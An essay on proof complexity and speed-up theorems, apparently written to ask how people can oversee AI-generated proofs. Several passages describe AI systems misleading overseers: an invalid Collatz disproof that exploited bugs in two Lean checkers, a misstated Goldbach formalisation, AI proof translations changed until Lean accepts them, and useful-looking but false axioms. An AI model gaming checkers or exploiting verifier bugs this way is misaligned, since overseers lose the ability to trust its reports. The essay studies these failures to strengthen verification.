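G states that PA has no proof of G with fewer than a googolplex symbols. If PA had such a proof, G would be false. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and PA can reproduce any finite calculation, so PA would also prove that G is false and therefore contradict itself. So if PA is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, no such proof exists and G is true.

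PA can also prove G. There are finitely many texts with fewer than a googolplex symbols, and PA can verify that each one is not a proof of G. Together these verifications prove G. But every PA proof of G has at least a googolplex symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write one down.

The argument that G is true took only a paragraph. It assumed that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If we add "PA is consistent" as an axiom, the paragraph becomes an ordinary short proof. We could replace the googolplex with any number that has a short description, so no computable function of the short proof's length bounds the length of the shortest PA proof.

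Gödel's own theorem concerns a series of theories. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes Gödel as writing that moving up one order shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

Gödel measured the length of a proof by its number of steps and never published a proof of the theorem. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, credits Mostowski (1952) and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971) with proving it for length measured in symbols. Steps are harder to work with because one step can contain a formula of any length, so there are infinitely many ten-step proofs.

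Rohit Parikh made progress in 1973 by showing that, in a version of PA that treats addition and multiplication as relations between numbers, if some fixed number of steps is enough to prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, then there is also a proof that A holds for every number. Let A(n) be "PA has no contradiction with n or fewer steps". Second-order arithmetic can prove every A(n) in the same number of steps, by proving that PA is consistent and then substituting n. If PA could also prove every A(n) in some fixed number of steps, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for the usual form of arithmetic, at every order.

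However, an overseer who judges a proof's length by counting its steps can be misled. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes a perverse set of axioms with which every theorem of PA can be proved in the same small number of steps. Each axiom has the form "A, and k = k", where k is a number that encodes an ordinary PA proof of A. A computer can recognise these axioms by decoding k and checking the proof. A then follows almost immediately, but only because the axiom contains the whole original proof.

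### Any new axiom shortens some proofs

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem applies to far more than the orders of arithmetic. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let S be any statement that T does not prove. Adding S as an axiom makes the proofs of some theorems of T much shorter, and no computable function bounds how much shorter.

Pudlak gives the proof, which takes only a few lines. Suppose some computable function f did limit the difference. A computer could then decide whether any statement B follows from T together with "not S":

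1. B follows from T and "not S" exactly when T alone proves "S or B".
2. If S is an axiom, "S or B" has a very short proof, whose length we can calculate from S and B.
3. So if T proves "S or B" at all, it does so within a length that f gives us. The computer can search every text up to that length.

But no program can decide what follows from a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. T together with "not S" is such a theory because T does not prove S, so the function f cannot exist.

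The theorem gives no reason to think that the new axiom S is helpful, because it guarantees shorter proofs only for statements of the form "S or B", which are trivial for anyone who accepts S. The axiom doesn't even have to be true. PA does not prove the false statement "PA is contradictory", so adding that statement as an axiom also shortens the proofs of infinitely many true theorems by more than any computable amount.

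### Boolos's curious inference

Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, gave a concrete example with no self-reference. We can read it as another claim about dominoes, this time numbered from 1. The premises are that domino 1 falls, that if any domino falls, so does the next, and that a function f obeys three rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

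The conclusion is that domino f(5, 5) falls. As in the earlier domino proofs, induction is not among the premises.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

The first row doubles x, the second gives powers of two, and the third gives towers of twos. In the fifth row, f(5, 3) equals the last entry of the table, and f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

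The conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic, where "for every" can refer to dominoes but not to sets of them. But *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) reports that Boolos showed every proof in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, the tower of 65,536 twos. Lemmas are allowed, but they don't shorten the proof enough. Each of the levels used earlier to reach domino 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ adds one two to the tower, so reaching domino f(5, 5) that way would take more than f(4, 4) levels.

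Second-order logic also allows "for every set". Its comprehension axiom states that for any condition, there is a set containing exactly the things that satisfy it. This makes a short proof possible:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains x, it also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.
2. Call n good if f(n, x) is in N for every x in N.
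3. The number 1 is good. To see this, note that f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, x) + 2, which is f(1, x + 1). The set of all x with f(1, x) in N is therefore inductive, so it includes all of N.
4. If n is good, so is n + 1. Again, f(n + 1, 1) is 2. If f(n + 1, x) is in N, then f(n, f(n + 1, x)) is in N because n is good, and this is f(n + 1, x + 1). The set of all x with f(n + 1, x) in N is therefore inductive and includes all of N.
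5. The good numbers thus form an inductive set, so everything in N is good. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N too.
6. The falling dominoes also form an inductive set, by the premises. This set includes all of N, so domino f(5, 5) falls.

The proof never works out how large f(5, 5) is. Written in full, it takes up less than a page, by Ketland's 2005 account.

Computers have since checked the inference. Researchers formalised it in MIZAR and OMEGA in 2007, and Ketland formalised it in Isabelle/HOL. Ketland wrote two versions, one with 18 lemmas that follows Boolos closely and one with 14. Isabelle's search procedures proved each lemma quickly, but Ketland defined sets such as N and chose the lemmas. A later Isabelle version is almost fully automated.

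Boolos also thought that standard first-order logic cannot be a good model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another, because we readily see that the inference in his example is valid. Ketland gives more ordinary examples, such as the pigeonhole principle with 100 people as the pigeons and 99 houses as the holes. First-order logic can express this without mentioning numbers, by using a separate variable for each person and each house, but Ketland estimates that the shortest proof in that form has more than 100 million symbols. With numbers and functions, the proof takes a few lines. Written without numbers, even the statement that a library has at least a million books would be about ten kilometres long in print.

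### Contradictions shorter than n

Boolos's bound concerns a single inference. Logicians have also measured how much longer proofs become without the axiom that a theory T is consistent. For each n, they compare proofs, with and without this axiom, of the statement "T has no contradiction with n or fewer symbols". T can prove this without the axiom by checking every text of up to n symbols, but with an alphabet of 20 symbols there are about 10¹³⁰¹ texts of 1,000 symbols.

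In 1986 Pudlák proved that much shorter proofs, of size at most polynomial in n, exist for many theories, including PA and the usual axioms of set theory. A theory like PA cannot define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to any fixed complexity. No line of an n-symbol proof is longer than n symbols, so one of these limited definitions covers all the lines. PA can then show that the axioms are true under this definition, that each rule leads from true lines to true lines, and that "0 = 1" is not true.

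The proofs cannot be much shorter than that. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports that Harvey Friedman had already found a lower bound of n^ε for some positive constant ε. The statement G, with n in place of the googolplex, has a very short proof from the assumption that T has no contradiction with m or fewer symbols, for some m polynomial in n. But every T proof of G has more than n symbols, so a T proof of the assumption must be nearly that long.

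Pudlák later brought the two bounds close together for theories with finitely many axioms, in a calculus that lets proofs name objects. The lower bound is proportional to n/(log n)² and the upper bound to n. With "T is consistent" as an axiom, we only have to substitute n, which takes about as many symbols as n has digits. For n = 10³⁰, ignoring constants, the proof needs at least 10²⁶ symbols without the axiom and perhaps a few hundred with it.

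The gap becomes much larger if we replace n with a fast-growing function of n. Pudlak shows that even then, T has a short proof that a T proof of the statement exists. If T is contradictory, it proves everything. If T is consistent, checking every text up to the limit will prove the statement. This reasoning can be carried out in T without doing the checking, so a checker who rejects the axiom can at least confirm that a proof exists. To conclude that the statement is true, the checker must also assume that whatever T proves is true.

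### Axioms that prove nothing new

An axiom can greatly shorten proofs even if it lets us prove no new statements in the original language. Most mathematicians work in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which here includes the axiom of choice. Gödel-Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes, which are collections that may be too big to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. GB proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF, so logicians call it a conservative extension of ZF.

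However, Pudlák proved that GB has much shorter proofs of some of these statements. One is that ZF has no contradiction shorter than a tower of n twos. GB has a proof of this whose size grows like n², but every ZF proof has size at least some fixed power of the tower.

The short proof works like the domino proof with levels. Robert Solovay found a property of numbers, defined using classes, that replaces "domino x falls". Zero has the property, and if x has it, so does x + 1. If x has it, no ZF proof with x or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction. GB does not allow induction for properties that refer to all classes, so it cannot conclude that every number has the property. If it could, GB would prove that ZF is consistent, which ZF cannot prove. But GB can define levels on top of the property and use them to prove that a tower of n twos has it.

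Solovay also showed that a ZF proof need be no larger than an exponential tower whose height is proportional to the square root of the GB proof's size. This bound is enormous but computable, whereas no computable bound exists for axioms that prove new theorems.

Not every richer theory shortens proofs as much. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes results by Caldon and Ignjatović about primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory. Allowing induction for statements that begin with an unrestricted "there is" shortens some proofs more than exponentially, but theories that also add sets of numbers don't shorten proofs significantly further.

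### More natural examples

Most of these examples are about proofs or a function chosen to grow quickly, but Friedman found one about rooted trees, which are branching diagrams with a single starting point. It states that for some n, in any sequence of n rooted trees whose kth tree has at most k + 10 points, some tree fits inside a later one. This can be proved in PA, but every such proof has at least as many symbols as a tower of 1,000 twos. There is a short proof in second-order arithmetic because the statement is a special case of a theorem by Joseph Kruskal.

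Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, studied another statement from ordinary combinatorics. Suppose every group of n numbers from 0 to N − 1 is given one of k colours. If N is large enough, there is always a set of at least m numbers whose groups of n all have the same colour, and whose size is at least its smallest member. Paris and Harrington showed in 1977 that PA can prove each particular case of this statement but cannot prove it for all k, m and n at once.

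Freund considers checkers who accept induction only for properties of limited complexity, measured by the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is". For groups of n numbers, induction with n − 1 blocks gives a short and natural proof that a suitable N exists. With n − 2 blocks, some cases have only proofs that are, in Freund's words, "ridiculously long". The number that encodes any such proof is larger than F(n − 3), where F is a function that eventually outgrows every function PA can prove to have a value for every input.

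The proofs are long because every suitable N is gigantic. One can compute a suitable N from any proof that such a number exists, and the result cannot be too much larger than the proof's code.

Freund argues that the long proofs also cannot follow one intelligible idea. Elementary reasoning should be enough to show that such an idea produces a correct proof for each n, but it cannot show that a function growing this fast always has a value. However, the theorem holds only for sufficiently large n, and Freund concedes that the first such n may be too large to matter in practice. Friedman's tree example avoids this problem because it is a single statement with a definite bound.

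### Accepting an axiom because it is useful

These lower bounds do not depend on any unproved conjecture, and they are far larger than the exponential bounds for propositional logic. But an overseer can avoid them by accepting the axiom. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent, that sets of numbers exist, or that induction works for complicated properties. Pudlak points out that the option of adding axioms also makes it difficult to explain why a statement is hard to prove. Even if somebody showed that ZF has no proof of P ≠ NP short enough to write down, adding the plausible axiom that ZF is consistent might make a short proof possible.

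An axiom that nobody has considered before is more troublesome. Suppose an AI system finds a principle that reduces thousands of book-length proofs to a page each, and proposes that people adopt it. The shorter proofs are not evidence that the principle is true, because a false axiom can shorten proofs as much as a true one. A contradictory axiom shortens them most of all, since everything follows from a contradiction in a few steps.

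Comparing the principle's consequences with known results may not expose the mistake either. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". An overseer who compared the enlarged theory with the theorems of PA would never find a disagreement.

A proof that the principle is conservative would be much better evidence. An overseer who trusts ZF and has checked the proof that GB is conservative over ZF can accept anything GB proves about sets. The overseer has to check that proof only once, and it guarantees that each such result also has a ZF proof, even if the ZF proof is too long to physically write down.

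An axiom that proves new theorems has no such guarantee. The overseer might ask for a proof that the enlarged theory is consistent, but if that theory proves the overseer's own theory consistent, the overseer's theory cannot provide one. A proof in the enlarged theory would not help either because, as Pudlák remarks, a consistency proof is useless in a theory we don't already believe to be consistent.

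The overseer could accept a weaker guarantee: a proof that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols, for an n larger than any text people will ever write. Pudlák conjectures that in such cases the overseer's theory has no proofs of this whose size is polynomial in n. Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP. Some weaker axioms are exceptions. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) considers "slow consistency", a weakened form of the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove slow consistency, but it does have polynomial-size proofs that adding it as an axiom creates no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols.

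Even this assurance would not show that the axiom is true, since the false axiom "PA is contradictory" creates no contradiction of any length. The overseer would still need an independent reason to believe the proposed axiom, such as an argument from its meaning.

Arguments outside mathematics also rely on premises that save work. An AI system might justify a claim about a large program with the premise that code that passes a certain set of tests never leaks private data. Accepting the premise could spare the overseer months of reading code, but the time saved is no reason to believe it. Here, at least, the overseer can gather evidence by reading a sample of the passing code in full and counting how often the premise fails.

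## Trusting a proof checker instead of reading the proof

Every lower bound so far applies to a person who has to follow the proof itself. The main objection to drawing pessimistic conclusions from them is that a person could follow the checker instead. Under Cook and Reckhow's definition, a computer can check a proof in any proof system in polynomial time, and a person can retrace the computer's steps.

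### A record of the checker's run

A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one square of the tape at a time, and a table of rules. A typical rule is "in state 5, if the square contains a 1, write a 0, move one square left and switch to state 8". Suppose such a machine checks a proof w of a statement A, and we write down every step it takes. Someone who knows no logic can check any one line of this record by looking up a rule and comparing a few symbols. The last line records that the machine accepted w.

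If w has n symbols, the record has at most p(n) steps, where p is the polynomial that bounds the checker's running time. This holds no matter how abstract the lemmas in w are or which axioms w uses. Every proof that a computer can check quickly therefore has a polynomial-size counterpart in steps a human can check, which seems to contradict the exponential lower bounds.

The argument extends to any computation an AI system performs. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer, except perhaps a quantum computer, with at most polynomial slowdown. A person with pencil and paper can simulate a Turing machine. So if an AI system works something out in t steps, a person could in principle do the same in a number of steps polynomial in t.

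A polynomial bound on checking time can be useless in practice. If the bound is n¹⁰⁰, an input of two symbols allows about 10³⁰ steps. Real proof checkers are much faster, but their runs are still too long for a person to check by hand. A modern processor performs 10¹² elementary steps in a few minutes, while a person checking one step a second would need about 32,000 years.

People could divide this work without explaining anything to one another. If we save the machine's complete state at a million points during the run, a million people can each check the steps between two neighbouring points. Each person would have a million steps to check, which would take about twelve days without sleep. Running the checker again on a second computer is far easier.

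### From "the checker accepted" to "the statement is true"

The record shows only that the checker accepted w. To conclude that A is true, a person must also know that any statement whose proof the checker accepts is true, which is the reflection principle for the proof system. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) defines this principle as a family of tautologies, one for each choice of sizes. Their variables stand for the symbols of a formula F, the symbols of a supposed proof, and an assignment x to F's variables. Each tautology states that if the supposed proof is a proof of F, then x makes F true.

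A person who accepts induction can prove in a few lines that a Frege system is sound, since its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. A more restricted checker may have no short proof of this.

The reflection principle also determines when one system can simulate another. If a sufficiently strong system P has short proofs of the reflection principle for a system Q, then P simulates Q. Kapytka (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inverse Cellular Automata via Proof Complexity*, explains why this holds when P is a constant-depth Frege system:

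1. Start with P's short proof of the reflection principle for Q.
2. Take a particular formula F and a Q-proof w of it. Put their symbols, coded as zeros and ones, in place of the variables for the formula and the proof. Only the variables for the setting x remain.
3. The claim "w is a Q-proof of F" now has no variables, and it is true. P can prove it simply by working out its value.
4. Modus ponens gives "x makes F true".
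5. Since the symbols of F are already filled in, P can derive F itself from this in a few more steps.

Step 3 is the record of the checker's run, written as a proof in P. It always has polynomial size, so any exponential growth must come from step 1.

The pigeonhole clauses show how this reconciles the two kinds of result. They have polynomial-size refutations in Frege systems, but every constant-depth refutation is exponentially large. Constant-depth Frege therefore can't have polynomial-size proofs of the reflection principle for Frege, since the five steps would then turn the short Frege refutations into short constant-depth ones. A reader limited to constant-depth formulas could thus follow the whole record of a computer accepting Buss's counting proof and still have no short way to conclude that the clauses are unsatisfiable.

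Kapytka uses the theorem in the other direction. In one proof system, the proof that a formula is contradictory is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove this system sound, so constant-depth Frege simulates it. The pigeonhole clauses need exponentially large proofs in constant-depth Frege, so they need exponentially large automata too. Likewise, if a restricted overseer can easily prove that a checker is reliable, proofs written for that checker cannot be much shorter than those the overseer could already accept.

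An overseer who wants the shorter proofs must therefore believe something about the checker that is hard to prove within the restriction. This is closely related to accepting a new axiom. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) considers proofs, in a theory T, that another theory S has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. If a computer can construct these proofs in T in polynomial time, then the proof system based on T simulates the one based on S. However, an overseer has to examine the checker only once and can then use it for every proof.

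### Proofs measured in terabytes

Mathematicians already accept theorems because a proof checker has verified them, without reading the proofs. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible even for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The paper expresses the problem as a formula with a variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first group. Every triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, these are "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅", which prevent all three numbers from being in the same group.

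A SAT solver running on 800 processor cores refuted the formula in about two days. The proof, in the DRAT format, takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading one character a second would need about six million years to finish it. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the same result, using a program whose own correctness has a formal proof. Such a program needs to be simple, so the proof must leave it very little to work out. The process had three main stages:

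- Solving the problem again took 508 days of processor time and produced 175 terabytes of proof.
- Converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871 days and expanded it to 389 terabytes.
- Checking the result took 2,608 days, although the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

Here the expansion for a more restricted checker only slightly more than doubled the proof.

An even larger proof concerns colouring the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that a + b = c never holds with a, b and c all the same colour. This is possible up to n = 160. The proof that it is impossible for n = 161 fills more than two petabytes, according to *Schur Number Five* (2017), and confirming it with a formally verified checker took just over 36 years of processor time.

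*The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists three things people must still believe after such a check: that the formula expresses the conjecture, that the program that writes the formula works correctly, and that the checker does too. The first cannot be formally guaranteed, because the conjecture starts as an idea in somebody's head. For the Pythagorean triples this is a small worry, since the rule for writing the clauses fits into two sentences.

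### When the checker is wrong

Most mathematics is awkward to express in propositional logic, so mathematicians use proof assistants such as Lean. In Lean, a component called the kernel checks every proof. The other components help people and AI systems write proofs, and mistakes in these components should do no harm because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof had 129 pages, and mathematicians spent months checking it.

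However, a kernel is a program and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. A proof could exploit this to derive a contradiction, and from it any other statement, so the reflection principle was false for the kernel as implemented.

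The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. More worryingly, the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen a public report about nanoda.

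De Moura, who created Lean, is somewhat reassured that fooling both checkers required two distinct bugs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed because he knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that a kernel missed. He also argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. A second checker protects well against accidental errors, because two programs seldom fail on the same proof by chance, but it protects less well against an AI system that keeps trying until both accept.

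By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but the proof relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and assumes that the set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

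Con-leche checks Lean's entire mathematical library in about 100 seconds, using eight threads. If each thread executes three billion instructions per second, the check takes 2.4 × 10¹² instructions, and a person retracing one instruction per second would need about 76,000 years.

The theorem also does not cover the software that runs con-leche, which could have bugs of its own. While testing a verified data-compression program, kirancodes found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs about the program did not cover (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Because of this risk, Lean's developers also made a version of con-leche in Rust, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. A fault in the surrounding software would now probably have to occur in two unrelated systems to go unnoticed.

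### Proofs about software

Checkers are useful for AI oversight partly because they can deal with programs as well as theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The project started with a collection of tests from Google, which feed many inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into formal claims about all inputs up to a certain size and proved them.

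EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the input size limit as 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million inputs of that size, too many to test one by one. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). At one line a second, reading them would take almost six years without a break. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

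The proofs show that, on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system, the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that returned a wrong answer could still pass if the test didn't check that answer.

### Whether formal proof only moves the trust

Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so one might doubt that the proofs give people better grounds for trust. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* while discussing how to evaluate AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to judge. They think formal verification reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people must still understand how the tools behave and check that the inputs are well specified.

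The best reply is that the trust moves to things that are easier to examine. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote of AI-written proofs that "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI system has to try again. The overseer has to trust the checker and the formal statement of what the proof establishes, but not the AI system. Kleppmann also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, which the Collatz file showed to be too optimistic. But once a checker is repaired, anyone can run every old proof through it again, which can't be done with the past judgements of a human reviewer who turns out to have been careless.

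The formal statement is the more difficult part, even though it can be much shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its formal proof takes 13 million. But even a short statement can be wrong in a way that is easy to miss. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrated this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts whole numbers, the result never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis wrote a statement that uses such a subtraction in place of "the two primes add up to the target". The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy it for every even target from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis tested, 6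 was the only one that 3 and 3 add up to.

Such errors also occur when nobody is trying to mislead. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) examined a cryptography library whose developers advertised parts as verified. Since August 2024, the formal specification of one algorithm had computed a different function from the published standard. The developers had also told the proof tool to assume that the code matched the specification, so no proof exposed the difference. Completing the proof would not have solved the problem, because it would have shown that the code matched an incorrect specification.

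Reading the statement alone may not be enough, since its meaning depends on definitions that may in turn depend on others. For a theorem about familiar objects, people have already examined most of these definitions. If an AI system has introduced new ones, an overseer must read every new one the statement relies on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, therefore recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. It notes that nobody had yet carried them out systematically for OpenAI's October release of mathematical papers. About 45% of those papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

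A checked theorem may also come with a written explanation that the computer never checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the two do not correspond. An AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so acceptance doesn't show that the original argument was sound. This matters little to an overseer who only wants to know whether the formal statement is true, but a great deal to one who hopes to learn why from the written version.

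A proof checker can only check formally stated claims, and many questions an overseer might ask have no formal statement. Lean can check a proof that a program never crashes, but no one has a formula for "this business plan is honest" or "this advice serves the user's interests".

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

It might seem simpler to build an AI system so reliable that people could trust its answers without a proof. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that such a system would have to miss some things that people can work out. Their theorem concerns a system that may answer a question or say "don't know", and it uses strict definitions:

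- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. Their reason may be a proof, a good track record or a mixture of the two.
- The system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system also has some chance of solving it.

No system can have all three properties. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it eventually stops on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for now that A is deterministic and always gives a response. Let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G is well-behaved. G runs forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops at once otherwise.

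If A output "well-behaved", G would run forever and the output would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never outputs this, so G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can conclude that G is well-behaved, which A can never output.

The full proof allows A to act at random or to run forever, and it uses a record like the one at the start of this section. The new program G takes a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P, and checks the record step by step. If the record is valid and ends with "well-behaved", G runs P on the same two inputs and outputs "Not" followed by the result. Otherwise, G outputs 0 and stops. If A is accurate, G always stops. But if some run of A on G ended with "well-behaved", then G, given itself and the record of that run, would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

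Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning problems and for finding routes through networks. They also cover systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, as long as the probabilities are approximately right. Unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, they do not claim that human minds can do something no machine can. The people in the theorem have an advantage only because they assume that A is accurate, in effect adopting a reflection principle for A. If that assumption is false, their proof about G fails.

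We can infer little from the theorem about how capable a trusted system could be in practice. The theorem's examples refer to the system itself, and the designers could build a second system that assumes the first is accurate. This second system could solve the problem about G, although there would be a similar problem that it couldn't solve.

An AI system paired with a proof checker fits within these limits. The checker is accurate and trusted but doesn't need to reason like a person, while the AI system can be as capable as its developers can make it and doesn't need to be trusted. If people accept only claims that the checker has approved, the pair counts as a single accurate and trusted system, so it must miss something. For example, if Lean's logic is consistent, as anyone who relies on Lean already believes, Lean cannot prove that it is.

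## Whether a short readable proof exists and can be found

An overseer who relies on a proof checker learns that a statement is true but not why. To learn why, a person needs a proof short enough to read. The lower bounds in earlier sections show that, in certain proof systems, some statements have no such proof. But most of those statements were designed to be hard to prove, so we can infer little from the bounds about how common such statements are.

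### Random formulas and real ones

In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi studied randomly generated formulas. For example, a formula might have 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, each made by choosing three variables at random and negating each one with probability 1/2. Any given setting of the variables makes a given clause true with probability 7/8. The expected number of settings that make every clause true is therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷, so the formula is almost certainly contradictory.

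Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that resolution almost always needs exponentially many steps to show that a random set of 6n three-literal clauses over n variables is unsatisfiable. For some constant ε > 0, the probability that every refutation has at least (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses approaches 1 as n grows.

The private-hole argument also works here, with clauses in place of pigeons. Random clauses overlap so little that we can satisfy any group of them whose size is at most a certain fraction of n, and medium-sized groups contain many private variables, which occur in only one clause of the group. Some line of every refutation depends on a medium-sized group and must contain all of that group's private variables. Because every refutation needs such a long line, every refutation must be long.

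For resolution, then, hard formulas are typical among random ones of this kind. Nobody knows whether they are also hard for Frege systems.

By contrast, SAT solvers routinely handle some engineering formulas with millions of variables, as Buss and Nordström report. When a solver finds one of these formulas contradictory, the record of its run is essentially a resolution refutation, so the formula has a refutation short enough for a computer to write down. A plausible explanation is that engineers build circuits and programs from parts that work together for a reason, and a proof can follow that reason.

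### Why mathematicians' truths have proofs

DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, raises a similar puzzle about mathematics. It starts from Timothy Gowers's principle that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Suppose it failed for some number n with 1,000 digits. We could prove this by showing that n − p is not prime for every smaller prime p. But there are about 10⁹⁹⁶ such primes, and nobody would call a proof that long a good reason. DeDeo therefore proposes a weaker principle, that every apparent coincidence has a reasonably efficient proof.

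Proof complexity makes even the weaker principle surprising. If NP and coNP differ, every proof system has tautologies with no polynomial-size proofs. DeDeo cites Uwe Schöning's result that there are at least 2^(εn) such tautologies of length n, for some positive ε, and adds that no efficient algorithm can identify them. Yet mathematicians who guess that a lemma is true often go on to prove it.

Schöning's count doesn't show that a tautology picked at random would usually be hard. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if ε is 1/2, the hard tautologies could be as rare as one string in 2^(n/2). We can also produce that many by padding, since if A is a hard tautology, so is "A, and (x or not x or B)" for every formula B.

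DeDeo suggests that a statement might have a good reason to be true without having an efficient proof. DeDeo's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which has so many unexpected consequences in other fields that mathematicians could take them as evidence for it, much as physicists favour a theory that unifies separate forces. The hypothesis now has a proof, so it no longer works as an example. P ≠ NP could replace it, since researchers also believe it on indirect evidence. But DeDeo points out that mathematicians use their sense of what is true to decide what to prove next, which would work badly if truths with good reasons often had no manageable proof.

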